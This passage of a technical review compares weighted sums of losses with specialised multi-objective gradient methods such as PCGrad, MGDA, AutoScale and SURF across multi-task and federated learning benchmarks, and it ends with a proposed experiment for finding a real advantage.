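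No method consistently beat the plain sum of the losses. On the face data, the confidence intervals largely overlapped, and PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop each took more than a week. PCGrad's average success rate on these tasks was slightly higher than the plain sum's, but the difference was not significant.

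Overlapping intervals don't prove that the methods are equal, especially with only three runs per method on the faces. For the street scenes, Kurin and colleagues chose the best epoch separately for each metric, so a method's scores for its two tasks can come from two different models. This treats all methods alike, but the scores cannot show how well any single model balanced the two tasks.

### Tracing the whole curve in translation

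In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained models to translate from English into French (40.9 million training examples) and one other language: Chinese (26.0 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (0.6 million). They used a Transformer with 120 million parameters, kept small so that the languages would compete for capacity.

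They set the weights through sampling. If 30% of the examples in a batch are French on average, the French loss has a weight of 0.3. Nine sampling shares from 10% to 90%, each with six learning rates, gave 54 models for each pair of languages. They then trained MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, RLW and GradNorm, which adjusts the weights to balance the lengths of the gradients. They used the same batch size and number of steps for all methods and tuned the learning rate for each.

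For French with Chinese and French with German, every specialised method ended on the trade-off curve produced by fixed weights. In most of the runs examined, their weights barely changed during training, so the methods were in effect using fixed weights too.

For Romanian, the training losses still formed a trade-off curve, but on test data a single mixture, with shares of about 30% and 70%, was best for both languages. The specialised methods produced nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on test data.

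Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. With a fixed weighted average, Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep for a similar slowdown. The deeper models improved the whole trade-off curve, so they were better whichever balance a user preferred.

The sweep takes a lot of compute, though. At the reported speeds, one run of 530,000 steps takes about 13 hours, so 54 runs take about 690 hours. Tuning MGDA over the same six learning rates takes about 184 hours. The sweep produces a whole curve, but someone who wants only one reasonable compromise might not need it. Xin and colleagues themselves call the grid search computationally prohibitive.

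### How tuning and scoring can decide the winner

Many papers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches, which differed only in where the grid started. The standard deviation of the best result across searches was six to seven times the standard deviation from rerunning the best setting with new random seeds. When error bars reflect only seeds, a method can therefore look better just because its grid happened to include a good learning rate.

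Published results on the face dataset show how large these effects can be. Across papers, the average error of a weighted sum ranges from 8.7% to 10.0%, and that of MGDA from 8.3% to 10.8%. Xin and colleagues obtained the following errors with their own tuning:

| Method | Validation error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.73 | 9.23 |
| PCGrad | 8.89 | 9.35 |
| MGDA | 9.24 | 9.53 |

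Reporting validation error instead of test error makes the weighted sum look half a point better, which is more than the 0.3-point gap between the best and worst methods on test data. Both teams worry about this practice. Kurin and colleagues name several papers that reported validation results, and Xin and colleagues found that many published figures resembled the validation scores they had obtained themselves.

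The ranking also depends on how the score weights the tasks. On French and Chinese, MGDA beats PCGrad and GradNorm if French counts for 90% of the score, but loses to both if the languages count equally. The results of all three methods lie on the same curve, and for any such weighting, training with some fixed sampling share does at least as well.

The two studies' findings on equal weights differ. On the street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on test data gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. Choosing a separate epoch for each metric may explain part of the difference, because it removes much of the need for one model to balance the tasks.

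### The exchange with the theorists

Xin and colleagues cited the theorem that, with convex losses, no method can beat a weighted sum with the right weights. Their experiments suggested that the non-convexity of neural networks does not change this. Hu, Xian and colleagues concluded that it does for linear networks with too few hidden units. They considered the experiments highly valuable and did not want to refute them, but objected that a theorem about convex losses cannot explain results from modern networks. They called for a new theory that can.

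Another question was whether networks trained on weighted sums with standard optimisers fail to reach the front at all. Hu, Xian and colleagues gave a definitive "yes" for linear networks, but their proof shows only that weighted sums miss some points on the front. A global minimum of a sum with positive weights is always on the front.

The theory and the experiments also conflict less than this exchange suggests. The translation and street-scene experiments each had two tasks, and with two tasks weighted sums reach the whole front even in the linear networks of Hu, Xian and colleagues. The two studies' benchmarks with three or more tasks were the faces and the robots, and both teams reported averages over tasks for these. Those averages could have hidden a failure of weighted sums to reach a balanced compromise.

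### Why weighted sums do so well

Some of the results arise because the network has enough capacity to fit every task. When Kurin and colleagues removed the regularisation on the face dataset, the plain sum and most specialised methods quickly drove every task's training loss towards its global minimum. The front of training losses is then close to a single point, so there is no trade-off to manage. The methods still differ in how well they generalise, but early stopping was enough for the plain sum to match the others.

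A front that is convex over the range tested explains the translation results better than model capacity does. The small Transformer showed a clear trade-off in its training losses, which rules out capacity. Weighted sums also traced a curve that looked continuous. On a front with a large dent, their solutions would jump from one side to the other, as they do in the two-client exponential example. A model that MGDA converges to is also a stationary point of some weighted sum, so it will lie on the same curve if the front is convex and training finds good minima.

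Kurin and colleagues propose that specialised methods act as regularisers. MGDA, for example, can stop at models where the summed loss could still fall, which resembles early stopping. In their unregularised experiment, the specialised methods began to overfit later than the plain sum. But they acknowledge that this can be only part of the explanation, and the Romanian result is evidence against it, because the scarce language needed more regularisation and the specialised methods did not provide it.

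Under-tuned baselines explain why earlier papers reported gains that later ones could not reproduce, but they are not evidence about the shape of the front. Evaluating methods by an average could hide a real advantage, because a weighted sum minimises an average, and a balanced compromise can score worse on it. This problem doesn't apply to the translation experiments, where Xin and colleagues plotted each language's loss separately.

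### Finding good weights in one run

If tuned weights are enough, the remaining problem is finding them with little compute. *AutoScale* does this within a single training run. Its developers trained a street-scene model with 19 sets of fixed weights and looked for measurements that distinguished good weights from bad. With good weights, the tasks had weighted gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. The condition number of the gradient matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, was also low.

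AutoScale uses the first 20% of training to find weights with these properties. Every 50 steps, it recalculates the weights that would have optimised the chosen measurement over those steps. It then averages the last ten sets of weights and uses that fixed average for the rest of training.

The table shows the average percentage by which each method's scores fall short of those from separate single-task models. Negative numbers mean the shared model was better. FAMO is a fast method that adjusts the weights based on how quickly each loss falls.

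| Method | NuScenes (driving) | Cityscapes (streets) | NYUv2 (indoor scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| AutoScale, low condition number | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |
| FairGrad | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 |
| FAMO | 2.87 | −0.92 | −1.73 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |

The searched weights have the best average on all three datasets, while equal weights do badly on Cityscapes. These results support the claim that tuned weights are enough, but not the claim that equal weights are. A run on NuScenes takes 156 hours, so 20 trials take more than 3,000 hours. Taking the best of 20 also gives the searched weights an advantage over any method that had fewer attempts.

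The choice of score matters here too. On NYUv2, FairGrad does better than the searched weights if the score adds up only the losses on tasks that got worse (1.04% compared with 3.29%). Someone who wants to avoid harming any task could reasonably prefer FairGrad there.

### Spacing weights along the front

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced models, which is another difficulty for a user who wants several compromises to choose from. Suppose client 1's loss is (x − 1)² and client 2's is 9(x + 1)². Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on client 1, with the rest on client 2, give models at x = −1, −0.93, −0.80, −0.50 and 1. About 92% of the front's length lies between the last two models.

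SURF, by Jiang and colleagues, corrects the uneven spacing. As the weight w rises from 0 to 1, the model moves along the front at a varying speed. The function Φ(w) is the share of the front's length covered by the time the weight reaches w. To space N + 1 models evenly along the front, SURF picks the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the example with five models, these weights are about 0, 0.89, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.

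Φ is usually unknown, so SURF estimates it. It trains models at the current weights, measures the distances between neighbouring loss vectors, chooses new weights and repeats. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives and under their assumptions, the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N². But these distances depend on the units of the losses, so rescaling one client's loss changes which models count as evenly spaced.

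In tests on simple decision problems, simulated control tasks and language models trained on competing rewards, SURF covered the Pareto front more evenly than the baselines with equal training budgets. The earlier result on hidden convexity gives some reason to expect weighted sums to work for language models, whose training usually penalises departures from a reference model. It does not guarantee this, because a real language model can represent only some policies.

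Better spacing cannot produce models that no weighted sum selects. In the exponential example, SURF would keep choosing weights closer to one half, but the models would still jump between −0.96 and 0.96.

### Comparisons from late 2025 and 2026

*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (December 2025) compared weighted sums with exact Pareto optimal search in an unusual setting, where one network edits the parameters of trained classifiers. On the Adult income data, the editing network had to reduce the difference in error rates between men and women while changing the classifiers' outputs as little as possible. The two methods produced similar fronts, but exact search covered much of its front with relatively few preference vectors, while weighted sums needed a more extensive search. The team compared the fronts on held-out data, but the guarantee of exact search applies only to the training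 objectives.

A broader comparison followed in November 2026. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, split the training loss of single-task models into several objectives. One experiment treated each class of images as an objective, which resembles a federation in which each client holds one class. The most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Test accuracies (%) were:

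| Training method | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all images | 71.97 | 38.96 |
| Equal weight for each class | 78.65 | 42.46 |
| UPGrad on class losses | 79.03 | 42.88 |
| MGDA on class losses | 79.51 | 29.18 |

Most of the gain came from giving the classes equal weight. UPGrad added about 0.4 points, which may be within the variation between runs, and unnormalised MGDA did far worse with 100 objectives. The improvement did not extend to the most common classes, where the ordinary average remained at least as good.

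Their largest gain in image quality was on a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. Dividing each gradient by its loss before applying MGDA reduced a standard measure of how unrealistic the images look from 79.0 to 46.6. But throughout training, the updates pointed in the same direction as the weighted sum's and differed only in length, so a better learning-rate schedule for the weighted sum might have achieved the same result.

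The experiment on drug-like molecules is more favourable to specialised methods. A model modified 1,000 molecules with the goal that each would pass thresholds for fat solubility, ease of synthesis and binding to a target protein. With a single combined reward, 23.5% passed all three, compared with 54.1% with aligned multi-task learning, which makes the gradients perpendicular and equally long before adding them. Aligned multi-task learning did better on fat solubility and binding but somewhat worse on ease of synthesis (72.6% compared with 77.9%). Counting only molecules that pass every threshold favours methods that balance the three properties, and an average score can hide a lack of balance. But Khosrowshahli and colleagues did not search the reward weights exhaustively, so a better weighting might have closed the gap.

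### From a few tasks to thousands of clients

These results only partly carry over to clients with non-i.i.d. data. The objection that specialised methods require extra computation is weaker in federated learning, because clients compute their own gradients anyway.

Sweeping the weights, by contrast, becomes much harder with more clients. If weights vary in steps of 10%, with zero allowed, two clients have 11 possible weightings. The six hospitals in the HIV study would have 3,003, and 100 clients would have about 40 trillion. Testing each weighting takes a full federated training run. In a network of phones, a client may take part only once, so the server could not measure how that client's weight affected its loss. Tuning the weights is realistic only for a few large clients or for groups of similar ones.

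Client drift also complicates the comparison, because sweeping FedAvg's weights may produce dominated models. A specialised method could then beat FedAvg even on a convex front, only because drift affects it less. The baseline therefore needs a drift correction or small enough local steps.

Existing federated experiments mostly use default or equal weights, and even these were hard to beat in the comparisons with FedMGDA+, FSMGDA and FedCMOO. The class experiment suggests that when clients differ greatly in size, trying equal client weights is an easy first step before changing the algorithm. When a weight sweep would take too much compute, an adaptive method could still help find reasonable weights in one run, as AutoScale does for tasks.

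### An experiment that could show an advantage

To show that separate gradients reach something a weighted average cannot, an experiment would need a front whose shape is known. Three clients would be enough, with data that truly conflict and a shared model too small to serve them all. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. **Map the front.** Train on many weighted sums from several random starts, and add weights wherever neighbouring models differ most. If a gap between their losses remains as the weights on either side converge, weighted sums are probably jumping over part of the front.
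2. **Show that the gap is a dent.** A straight or missing stretch of front also leaves a gap. Tchebycheff scalarisation can search inside it for models that lie above the flat boundary joining the weighted-sum solutions and that no other trained model dominates. Model E in the earlier example lies only 0.02 above the line from A to B, so random variation between runs would have to be much smaller than that.
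3. **Tune every method equally.** Each method should get the same total budget of computation and communication, including the search for weights, learning rates and regularisation. Tchebycheff scalarisation belongs among the competitors too. If it reaches the same models, the advantage comes from the objective, not from handling the gradients separately.
4. **Measure each client's held-out loss.** The researchers should set a ceiling for each client's loss in advance and report all the losses, not only their average. For accuracy, a client needs about 2,100 test examples to bring the standard error down to one percentage point when the true accuracy is 70%.

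A specialised method would have a real advantage if it repeatedly met all the ceilings on new data when no weighted sum did. A small network whose best solutions can be computed directly would give a cleaner test than a large one, where an undiscovered model might dominate the compromise. The clients would also need a reason to want one fixed model, because choosing at random among weighted-sum models might meet the same ceilings on average.
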